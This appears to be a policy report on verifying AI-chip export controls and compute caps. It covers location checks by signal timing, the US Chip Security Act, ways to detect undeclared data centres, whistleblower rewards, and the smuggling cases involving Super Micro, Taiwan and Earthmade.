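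The method depends on the chip's key staying secret and the landmark servers being secure. Better physical protection of the key would make the results much more trustworthy than they are on existing chips, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) accept that a capable adversary could defeat the check, but think it is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive. That standard is reasonable for catching commercial smugglers, but a treaty between the United States and China would need a higher one.

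### From prototype to product

Engineers have already made a rudimentary version work on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, they used ordinary Google cloud servers, so a verifier might not have to build a special network. A demonstration with a cooperative owner is good evidence that the timing works, but little evidence of whether a smuggler could defeat the check.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers can use to monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The tool estimates a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. Avellar and Grunewald expect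 this feature first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

Customers choose whether to install the software, so it should help a company that wants to keep track of its own chips, but a company that is hiding chips would not install it. In November 2026, shortly before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This is an improvement, but Nvidia decides which providers have to comply and could presumably drop the requirement later.

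The cost looks small. Avellar and Grunewald put it at under $1 million to develop the chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. Estimates of the time needed differ more. One estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank where Grunewald works, was as little as six months, while Scher and Thiergart expected two to four years. The longer estimate may partly reflect their interest in treaties, where the adversary would be a government.

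### Chips that do not answer

Signal timing works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot track chips through shipping and storage. Smuggling typically happens in transit. Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company or distributor often imports the chips legally into a third country, such as Malaysia, and that they are then relabelled and shipped on to China. Signal timing would rarely catch this as it happened, but it could reveal the loss afterwards if the registry set a deadline for every exported chip to respond for the first time.

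Chips that have not been smuggled also stop responding. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year. At that rate, 4,500 of every million exported chips would fail each year, or about 375 a month. Chips that owners had switched off for repairs or kept as spares would not respond either. Officials would need another way to tell all these chips from smuggled ones.

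Avellar and Grunewald suggest inspecting the chips themselves. Officials would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Even a broken chip, which cannot answer a signal, can pass this test. Embassy staff would need training to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers, and secure rooms to store the chips, so Avellar and Grunewald would start with a few high-risk countries.

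They expect the requests to add only a small fraction to the swapping that data centres already do. That depends on how widely officials spread the requests. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching an owner that was missing 1 per cent of its chips, officials would have to request about 300, whether the owner had 10,000 chips or a million. This would add little to the work of an owner of a million chips, which would replace about 4,500 a year anyway. But an owner of 10,000 would normally replace about 45, so 300 requests would be more than six times its usual number of swaps. Random returns therefore seem better suited to checking a whole country's imports than a single data centre.

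An auditor could check a single building from abroad by directing a video tour, telling staff which rack to open and asking them to hold up a code to show that the video is live. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as less effective than a visit, partly because AI can now generate convincing video, but it needs far fewer people.

### The Chip Security Act

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces US controls on chip exports. The Chip Security Act would make the bureau require some form of location check for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, were among those who introduced it in the House.

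The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's bill record, *Chip Security Act*. The vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. In June, Huizenga proposed another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

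| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required check | Location verification | Audits, attestations, signals or another method | The same |
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
| How far the requirement goes | Techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" | The same, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
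| Reports of failed checks or tampering | Required within 180 days | Final rule must require them, within one year | Final rule may require them, within one year |
| Study of stronger checks | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger checks after the study | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The bill has become weaker with each version. The change to the reporting rule consists of little more than the word "may", but it matters because if exporters did not have to report failed checks, the Bureau might never learn about the chips it most needed to find.

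The June text, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives Commerce a choice of methods, which can differ by region and by company:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic attestations that every chip is accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
- signal timing with a trusted landmark server;
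- any other method that gives Commerce significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Attestation is the weakest of these because it relies on the company's own word. The amendment limits this risk by requiring American companies that use the option to show that they control the chips continuously, including during repair and disposal. The option would make sense for a data centre that Microsoft runs abroad, but the requirement would exclude a distributor that resells the chips. Violating the section would count as violating the main export-control law, so a company that signed a false attestation could face that law's penalties.

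Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a "periodic" audit need not be unannounced, and that an operator with enough warning can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman is a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, but this reading seems right, since an audit on the same date every year would satisfy the text. Commerce could fix this by requiring short notice in its regulations. Avellar and Grunewald would let Commerce choose between scheduled and unannounced visits according to the risk.

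Rehman also objects to the deadlines. If Congress passed the Act in December 2026, the first checks would be due by December 2027. Commerce would have until December 2028 to study stronger checks and, if it wanted them, until December 2030 to require them. Commerce could move faster, but at the present rate of sales a great many chips could leave the country before the rules applied.

The Act would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. This record would be the beginning of a chip registry, and Rehman argues that it should be compulsory because a future treaty would need it. The amendment would not apply to chips inside the United States. That makes sense for a measure against smuggling, but if the record were used to enforce a worldwide cap on training, it would leave out most of the world's AI computing power.

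Under the June text, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require kill switches (which would let somebody turn a chip off remotely), geofencing (which would stop a chip working in the wrong place) or any location check that needs changes to the hardware. The text is often described as a bar on kill switches and geofencing, but these clauses limit only what the Act itself requires. They do not forbid Commerce from using any other powers it has.

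The Bureau would have few people to do this work. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more employees and $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Ten people could write the regulations and process reports, but they could not regularly inspect data centres around the world, so companies or private auditors would have to do most of the checking. Avellar and Grunewald want the Bureau to accredit independent auditors, but no such scheme exists yet.

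### Will the defence bill include it?

By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its defence bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Senate version contained the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to China, The Korea Times reported in November (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*). Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single text.

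The Act's prospects improved that month, as Congress looked more closely at Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with the unexplained gap in its chip numbers. According to Lau and colleagues, the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. The White House had commented on the other two bills without endorsing them.

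On 3 December Congress was still considering the measures, and lawmakers were already circulating revised wording. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*. The Chip Security Act might not be among them, because it was still unclear whether the final text would keep it.

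### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In 2025, Nvidia privately told congressional staff that tracking would require entirely new technology and that smugglers would easily fool it, according to former staffers who spoke to Semafor. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) repeats their account.

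Foster gives a very different account. He says that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it, according to Newsroom America. Foster's word alone would not settle the matter, because he sponsors the bill and has an interest in making it look workable. Nvidia's own software is better evidence. The company sells a tool for estimating which country a chip is in, so it can hardly claim that such a tool is impossible to build.

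It is fairer to call the check untested, because nobody has yet run it on a large number of exported chips whose owners wanted to defeat it. The June amendment partly addresses this by giving Commerce 210 days to assess the methods and report to Congress before it writes the final rule. The industry had asked for a review of technical feasibility in July 2025, but wanted it done before Congress legislated. Commerce can also choose among methods, so if signal timing proved unreliable, it could still require audits, which are clearly feasible.

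### Would it create security holes or cost sales?

Nvidia's lobbyists also warned that location tracking would make chips vulnerable to hackers. In August 2025 the company's chief security officer wrote that backdoors and kill switches "would be a gift to hackers". That is a good argument against kill switches, but the Act does not require them. A chip can sign a random number without letting the server control the chip. Avellar and Grunewald would give the signing function only a limited connection to the rest of the chip. Any new software could still contain a mistake, but the risk should be much smaller than the risk from a kill switch.

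Customers may also worry about privacy. The server doesn't need access to the data a chip is processing, and it usually gets only a rough location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a version in which the chip would work out its own position and report only that it was in a permitted area. This would reveal even less but require more secure hardware than today's chips have.

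The commercial objection is harder to dismiss, because it depends on what foreign buyers believe. Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips after the bill appeared, and other governments might also distrust hardware that reports to an American server. Some could turn to Huawei. It makes too few chips to replace Nvidia for now, but switching will become easier if Chinese production grows.

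The bill's supporters think verification could increase sales. The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), posted on the website of its House sponsor, Rep. Huizenga, suggests that reliable checks could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. That is plausible for places such as Malaysia, where fear of diversion is a major reason for restricting sales, but the Act only asks Commerce to recommend such changes. Commerce could waive the requirements entirely if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and did not serve national security, and that its other powers had not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice.

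Nvidia also argues that there is little smuggling to stop. In October 2026 it described the known diversion as insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up about 37 per cent of China's total computing power at the end of 2025. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling would be about a fifth of the total.

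Legal chip sales to China could make location checks less useful. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that location verification makes sense only if the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. A check could confirm that such chips had reached the approved buyer's country, but there would be no diversion to China to detect.

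Location checks also cannot stop anyone from using a diverted chip. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, which the chip would have to verify before it could connect. This would make a smuggled chip much less useful, and the same system could in principle enforce a compute cap. But a chip that refuses to connect without a licence comes close to having a kill switch, so the security objection to this bill would be much stronger.

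## Can undeclared AI data centres be found?

Location checks work only on registered chips. Chips sold before the registry began, or smuggled to avoid it, may be running in an undeclared data centre, and inspectors can demand entry only if someone tells them where it is.

### Which part of enforcement fails first?

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. They divide the work into three problems:

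- preventing monitored sites from breaking the rules;
- making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites;
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

They sorted the measures in their eight proposals under these headings and asked whether each problem could still be solved as violations became possible at smaller sites. For hidden sites, they compared four sizes, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100, using published figures on buildings, cooling equipment and electricity use, but did not run a search of their own.

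One analysis found that as the cap on compute is lowered, detecting undeclared sites is the first part of enforcement to fail. At any cap, inspectors in a monitored building can watch every chip and cut the power if they are unsure what the chips are doing. New chips are easier to trace because they come from a handful of suppliers. But a smaller undeclared site looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more ordinary buildings of that size to confuse it with.

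That ranking is probably right, though the assumptions favour it. Koopmanschap and Barten count a complete shutdown as a solution for monitored sites, and they leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which they accept may matter sooner than technical ones. They also point out that if every new chip went to a monitored site, the search for hidden sites would be needed only once, when the agreement began. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates suggest that governments are far from ensuring this.

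Some of the proposals, such as *Building the Pause Button*, include no method of finding undeclared sites, although that paper does provide for challenge inspections. *A Narrow Path* would use satellites, aircraft and electricity monitoring to find them but does not include challenge inspections.

### What shows from above

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, which has to leave the building. When Epoch AI maps data centres from satellite images, it looks for cooling equipment on the roof or around the perimeter, according to TechSpot. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate how this evidence weakens as sites get smaller. The last two columns of the table are calculated for H100s at 50 per cent utilisation.

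| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Detectable if nobody hides it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Yes | Under 6 hours | 234 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | The same | Mostly | 2.3 days | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Much less often | 23 days | 64 years |
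| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Hardly ever | 234 days | 640 years |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would stand out. A site with 1,000 H100s has chillers that look like those on a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

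Satellites could help to enforce a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, because reaching it in a reasonable time would require a very large site. They would be much less useful for enforcing the strictest cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, which a 1 MW site could exceed in just over three weeks.

The main evidence for drawing the line at 10 MW is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and none of the four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The sample apparently included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's accuracy in that range is unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis. It shows that detection is possible at that size, but it does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than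 the public research describes.

Discovering a data centre is also harder than recognising one in a picture, because a searcher has to decide which pictures to look at. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any news report, rumour or database, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure is a tenth of that, at 10 MW. A government could examine far more images than Epoch AI can, but 10 MW looks optimistic for a search that relies on public sources.

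Satellites are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, according to Scher and Thiergart, who think it may even be hard to tell a data centre from other industrial buildings. They suggest adding infrared images, since a building full of constantly running chips may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, describes infrared as particularly promising for concealed sites. It also notes that the IAEA routinely uses satellite images to check what states have told it and to plan inspections. This seems the right model for AI too, with a suspicious image leading to a question or a visit.

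Deliberate concealment makes all of this less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding the larger one would be difficult. They regard this as one of the least certain parts of their analysis. Their only upper limit is a rough one, on the order of a million H100-equivalents, based on the global stock of chips.

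### Following the electricity

Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's demand stays high and nearly flat. An electricity company could look for this pattern in its records. Demand of 10 MW is easy to see but hard to attribute to a data centre, because smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can look similar. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A 0.1 MW site would not stand out among millions of American businesses.

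The electricity company also has to cooperate, which a hostile government could prevent, and a site that generates its own power doesn't appear in the company's records. But satellite images of generators can reveal a site. Epoch AI spotted the gas turbines that supply xAI's Colossus 2 data centre near Memphis, even though xAI had put them across the state border in Mississippi, TechSpot reports.

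Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining electricity records with images, since one method may detect a site that the other misses. How much this helps depends on what investigators do when the methods disagree. Suppose a country has a million commercial buildings and one hidden data centre. Each method has an 80 per cent chance of flagging the data centre and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other buildings, and their errors are unrelated. If investigators follow up every building that either method flags, they have a 96 per cent chance of including the data centre, but also about 19,900 false leads. If they follow up only the buildings that both methods flag, the false leads fall to about 100, but so does the chance of including the data centre, to 64 per cent.

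Even 100 false leads is five times the yearly quota of 20 inspections in the two draft treaties. The real number would probably be higher because the two methods' errors are related. A hospital, for example, has large chillers and uses electricity all night, so both methods would tend to flag it. Investigators would need other information to shorten the list before requesting an inspection.

### Paper trails and intelligence

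Purchase records, building permits and company documents can supply some of the evidence. They are especially useful before a site opens, when there is no heat or power demand to measure. Developers often hide planned American data centres behind holding companies, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC, but the tracking company Cleanview still found more than 500 planned sites (*How we identified 500+ planned data centers*). This suggests that investigators can get through ordinary commercial secrecy fairly easily in a country with open records. They would have much less to work with if the government controlled the records and wanted the site hidden.

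Foreign investigators could still use customs data to track chips and other important components into the country, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. They may also soon have more sales records to consult, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires chip exporters and overseas data centres to investigate who owns their customers.

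Intelligence agencies can collect information without permission, but a training run gives them little to intercept because the heavy traffic passes between chips inside the building. Outside traffic, such as downloads of training data, is modest and intermittent, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a careful owner could hide it. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals could help confirm an underground site, but they have to be nearby, so someone must already suspect the location.

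Baker and colleagues point out that other countries may also find intelligence hard to check. A government with a secret source might have to choose between exposing it and asking the treaty's council to trust an unsupported accusation. A satellite photograph that any member could buy would be easier to use, even if it showed less.

### What happens when the threshold falls?

Scher and colleagues cite a rate of algorithmic progress that cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about two years and one month.

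Suppose 10²⁷ FLOP is the right cap today. A developer with 100,000 H100s could reach it in 234 days, using a 100 MW site that would be hard to miss. Twenty-five months later, 10,000 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time. After another two years or so, 1,000 would be enough, and the site would use the same kind of chillers as a supermarket.

If governments left the cap at 10²⁷, they could still find most sites capable of breaking it, but a developer could legally build the model that the cap was meant to prevent. To keep that model illegal, governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and their search would then miss more and more of the sites that could build it.

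The rate is uncertain, but only a very large error would change this conclusion. A tenfold fall would take about three years and four months if the requirement only halved each year, and 17 months if it fell fivefold each year.

Better hardware makes undeclared data centres harder to find. The figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on H100s, and newer chips generally do more calculation per unit of electricity, so the same computing power would fit into a smaller and less visible site. Developers are also getting better at training over slow connections, which would let them spread a training run across several buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten mention consumer graphics cards as another possible route but do not analyse them.

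Stopping the supply of new chips would help, but it would not make hidden chips harmless. In about two years, at the cited rate, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could do what 10,000 can do now, without its owner buying more chips. The authorities would therefore need to find as many hidden chips as possible early, while the sites that matter are still large. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether limits on research could slow the fall in the compute needed, but have not done so themselves.

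### Paying people to tell

An undeclared data centre needs people to install and maintain its chips, and any of them could report it. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes as one of six main ways to verify an agreement, and satellite images only as a supplement. Such programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are.

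If each of 200 employees independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a site in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent. With 20 employees, it would be 18 per cent. If a reward raised each person's chance to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one report from the smaller group would rise to 64 per cent. These figures are too high, because the owner of a hidden site would choose loyal people and watch them. But they suggest that rewards could matter most at small sites, where the physical methods are weakest.

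The US Senate unanimously passed a scheme to reward people who report breaches of export controls on 20 May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a person whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. Foreigners would qualify, but people on certain US sanctions and export blacklists would not. Informants could report anonymously, but the Commerce Department could require their names before paying them and would pay only for information given under penalty of perjury.

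The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, would have to open an investigation. Employers could not punish whistleblowers for lawful reports. An employee dismissed for making one could sue for reinstatement, legal costs and double the lost pay.

The bill has not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Senate's bill was still pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), and the House had apparently not voted on it by early December. In November, The Korea Times listed three chip bills in the Senate's defence bill, and this was not one of them. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress is sworn in on 3 January, its sponsors will have to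 reintroduce it.

The awards could be large. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed a $95 million penalty on the software company Cadence in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. If a qualifying tip had led to that case, the informant could have received between $9.5 million and $28.5 million.

Whistleblower.law, which represents informants and so has an interest in the bill, argues that rewards have worked in other areas of enforcement. The Securities and Exchange Commission offers the same 10 to 30 per cent for tips about securities violations, and had paid out more than $2 billion by late 2024. This is good evidence that insiders will report companies for money, but much weaker evidence that they would report a secret government facility, where the penalty for talking could be prison or worse.

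Investigators would also need the capacity to follow up the tips. The Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that investigators already had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. The administration has asked to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 posts. Without a similar increase, a large number of new tips might mostly add to the backlog.

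People who do compliance or internal audit work are among those best placed to notice missing chips, but if they learned of a violation through that work, they would generally have to report it inside the company and wait 120 days before qualifying for an award. There are exceptions, such as when the company is obstructing an investigation. Otherwise, the chips could be moved far away during the wait.

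The scheme is also poorly suited to finding hidden data centres. It covers only violations of export controls, so it would pay nothing for a report of a secret site in the United States that used legally bought chips, or a site in China that used Huawei's. Even when the chips had been smuggled, the informant would be paid only if the department collected a fine, which could be impossible if the smuggler was a shell company with no money. An engineer in China would gain little from the right to sue an employer in an American court.

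A treaty body could instead pay informants for a confirmed location, whether or not anyone was fined. It would need its own budget for this, and some informants would need a safe country to move to.

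## What have chip-smuggling cases shown about checks and prosecutions?

Export controls already combine tracing, inspection and criminal law. Sellers keep records of who bought each server, officials visit foreign warehouses to check that the machines are there, and people who smuggle chips can go to prison. Smuggling cases are therefore the best available evidence of how well the three tools work when someone with a lot of money at stake tries to defeat them. Much of this evidence comes from indictments, which are unproven accusations unless the defendant has pleaded guilty.

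### The offence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send certain goods to certain countries. Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, and servers containing them, need a licence for China and Hong Kong. But a seller can ship H100 servers to Malaysia or Singapore without one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. A smuggler can therefore buy servers openly by naming a customer in Kuala Lumpur, and has to hide only the onward shipment to China.

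To win a conviction, a prosecutor must prove that the goods needed a licence, that nobody had one, and that the defendant acted wilfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was illegal. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Prosecutors often charge conspiracy, which makes the agreement itself the crime, so they do not have to trace every shipment to its destination. In an earlier case about electronic components, for example, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that two people "knowingly and willfully" agreed to break the export rules.

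A customer's false statement about the final user gets the servers out of the country and also gives the manufacturer a defence, because prosecutors must prove wilfulness. But the statement is risky for whoever makes it, because a jury would find it hard to believe that someone who forged papers or set up fake servers thought the sale was legal. The Commerce Department can fine a company up to twice the value of a transaction without proving wilfulness, but civil violations don't carry prison sentences.

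### Visiting the buyer

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security carries out end-use checks. Its officers can visit a buyer before the bureau grants a licence, to see whether the buyer is a real business that could use the goods, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are still there. When a sale needs no licence, no application prompts a visit before the sale, and a visit after delivery may come months after the servers have gone.

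American officers have no right to enter a foreign warehouse, so an end-use check is legally weaker than a challenge inspection. But the Bureau can restrict sales to a buyer it cannot check, which gives buyers who want more chips a reason to allow checks. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused government no comparable incentive. The threat of sales restrictions works less well on a front company, because its owners can close it and start another.

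The Bureau also has few resources for enforcement. Its enforcement budget is $122 million, and the servers in the Super Micro case alone allegedly sold for about 20 times that amount.

### The dummy servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, a California company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

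The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to the buyer through Taiwan. The buyer then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. The release doesn't give a total for what reached China, but alleges that at least $510 million worth of servers assembled in the United States went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

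When Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, they held up shipments and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made the buyer appear to have enough data-centre space for its purchases. KEYT reports that one auditor was allegedly being entertained elsewhere at the buyer's expense while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the servers.

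The servers in the pictures were allegedly dummies. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas after the real servers had gone to China, including some for a company audit in August 2025, and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection that December. To prepare for the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Sun is also accused of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to The Indian Express' account of the indictment.

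Surveillance cameras filmed the two men preparing the dummies, and investigators evidently obtained the group's encrypted messages. The Justice Department's release does not explain how investigators first learned of the scheme or whether the officer believed Sun. The charges came only three months after the inspection, which suggests an investigation was already under way. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) claims full cooperation with the investigation but does not say when it began. The case is therefore poor evidence that the end-use check caught anyone.

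Switching on servers chosen by the inspector would have been a simple and better check. If every server in a warehouse is a dummy, testing one is enough. If half are dummies, testing five at random gives about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. Verifying a signature made with a key inside the chip would be better still, because a smuggler can move a sticker with a hair dryer but cannot move the key. The photographs also show why remote audits are weak, since staff at the site can decide what the auditor sees.

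Super Micro's compliance staff were suspicious enough to stop shipments, so it seems a little unfair to say, as a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) did, that the compliance function had apparently failed to detect the scheme. If the allegations are true, the staff's main problem was that a board member responsible for bringing in business could help overrule them.

On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and to a fourth count concerning obstruction of justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun made a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the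 scheme.

Sun's guilty plea does not establish what Liaw knew, which will presumably be the main issue at Liaw's trial. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court moved that trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena.

### Empty racks in Taiwan

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people with illegally exporting servers containing Nvidia's newer B300 chips to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight. The accused include an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro, but neither company is accused of wrongdoing.

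The sellers required company staff to visit a customer before it could buy more than eight high-end servers. The customer in this case, Flying Tiger, claimed to have leased space from the data-centre operator Chief Telecom. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* reports that the Nvidia manager and a Super Micro employee allegedly took unsuspecting colleagues to Chief Telecom's building and concealed from them that Flying Tiger had not leased enough space. The manager then allegedly told Nvidia's executives that the inspection had been completed and asked them to approve the order.

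Super Micro agreed to sell Flying Tiger 130 servers. Prosecutors say 74 reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Authorities seized the other 56 before they could be shipped to Japan with false documents. Super Micro says its cooperation led to the arrests of two former employees.

Checking that a buyer has room for its chips is a good way to catch a front company, but in this case the people who made the visit allegedly wanted the sale to go through. A project manager at Chief Telecom is also accused of helping, so even a call to the landlord might have produced a false answer. An independent inspector would have had a better chance, especially one who counted the available racks and asked to see the electricity contract.

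Nvidia and Super Micro disagreed about who should have prevented the scheme. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company explained the rules rigorously and that Super Micro needed to do better. Super Micro replied that its policies matched those of companies such as Nvidia, and it called for industry-wide solutions. Both companies had staff on the visit, and each could reasonably have thought the other was checking.

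Taiwan's prosecutors are seeking a five-year sentence for the Nvidia manager for forgery and breach of trust. That is the maximum for those charges, while the American export offence carries up to 20 years. However, the Taiwanese case is the only one of the three major cases with a reported seizure. The authorities could act while the servers were still in Taiwan, without needing another government to intercept them.

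### The email about 27 servers

Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles. Officers arrested him in early October 2026 on charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling goods out of the country and conspiring to launder money. According to the Los Angeles Times, prosecutors allege that he sent more than $300 million of restricted hardware to China and sold servers to the Chinese government. He allegedly told manufacturers that the customers were in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, then used freight companies there to send the goods on.

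One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, for about $7.6 million. The packing list showed a shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China. It isn't clear whether the official told anyone in Washington. If not, the Malaysian government had been told that the servers were in China while the U.S. government still had a record showing them in Malaysia.

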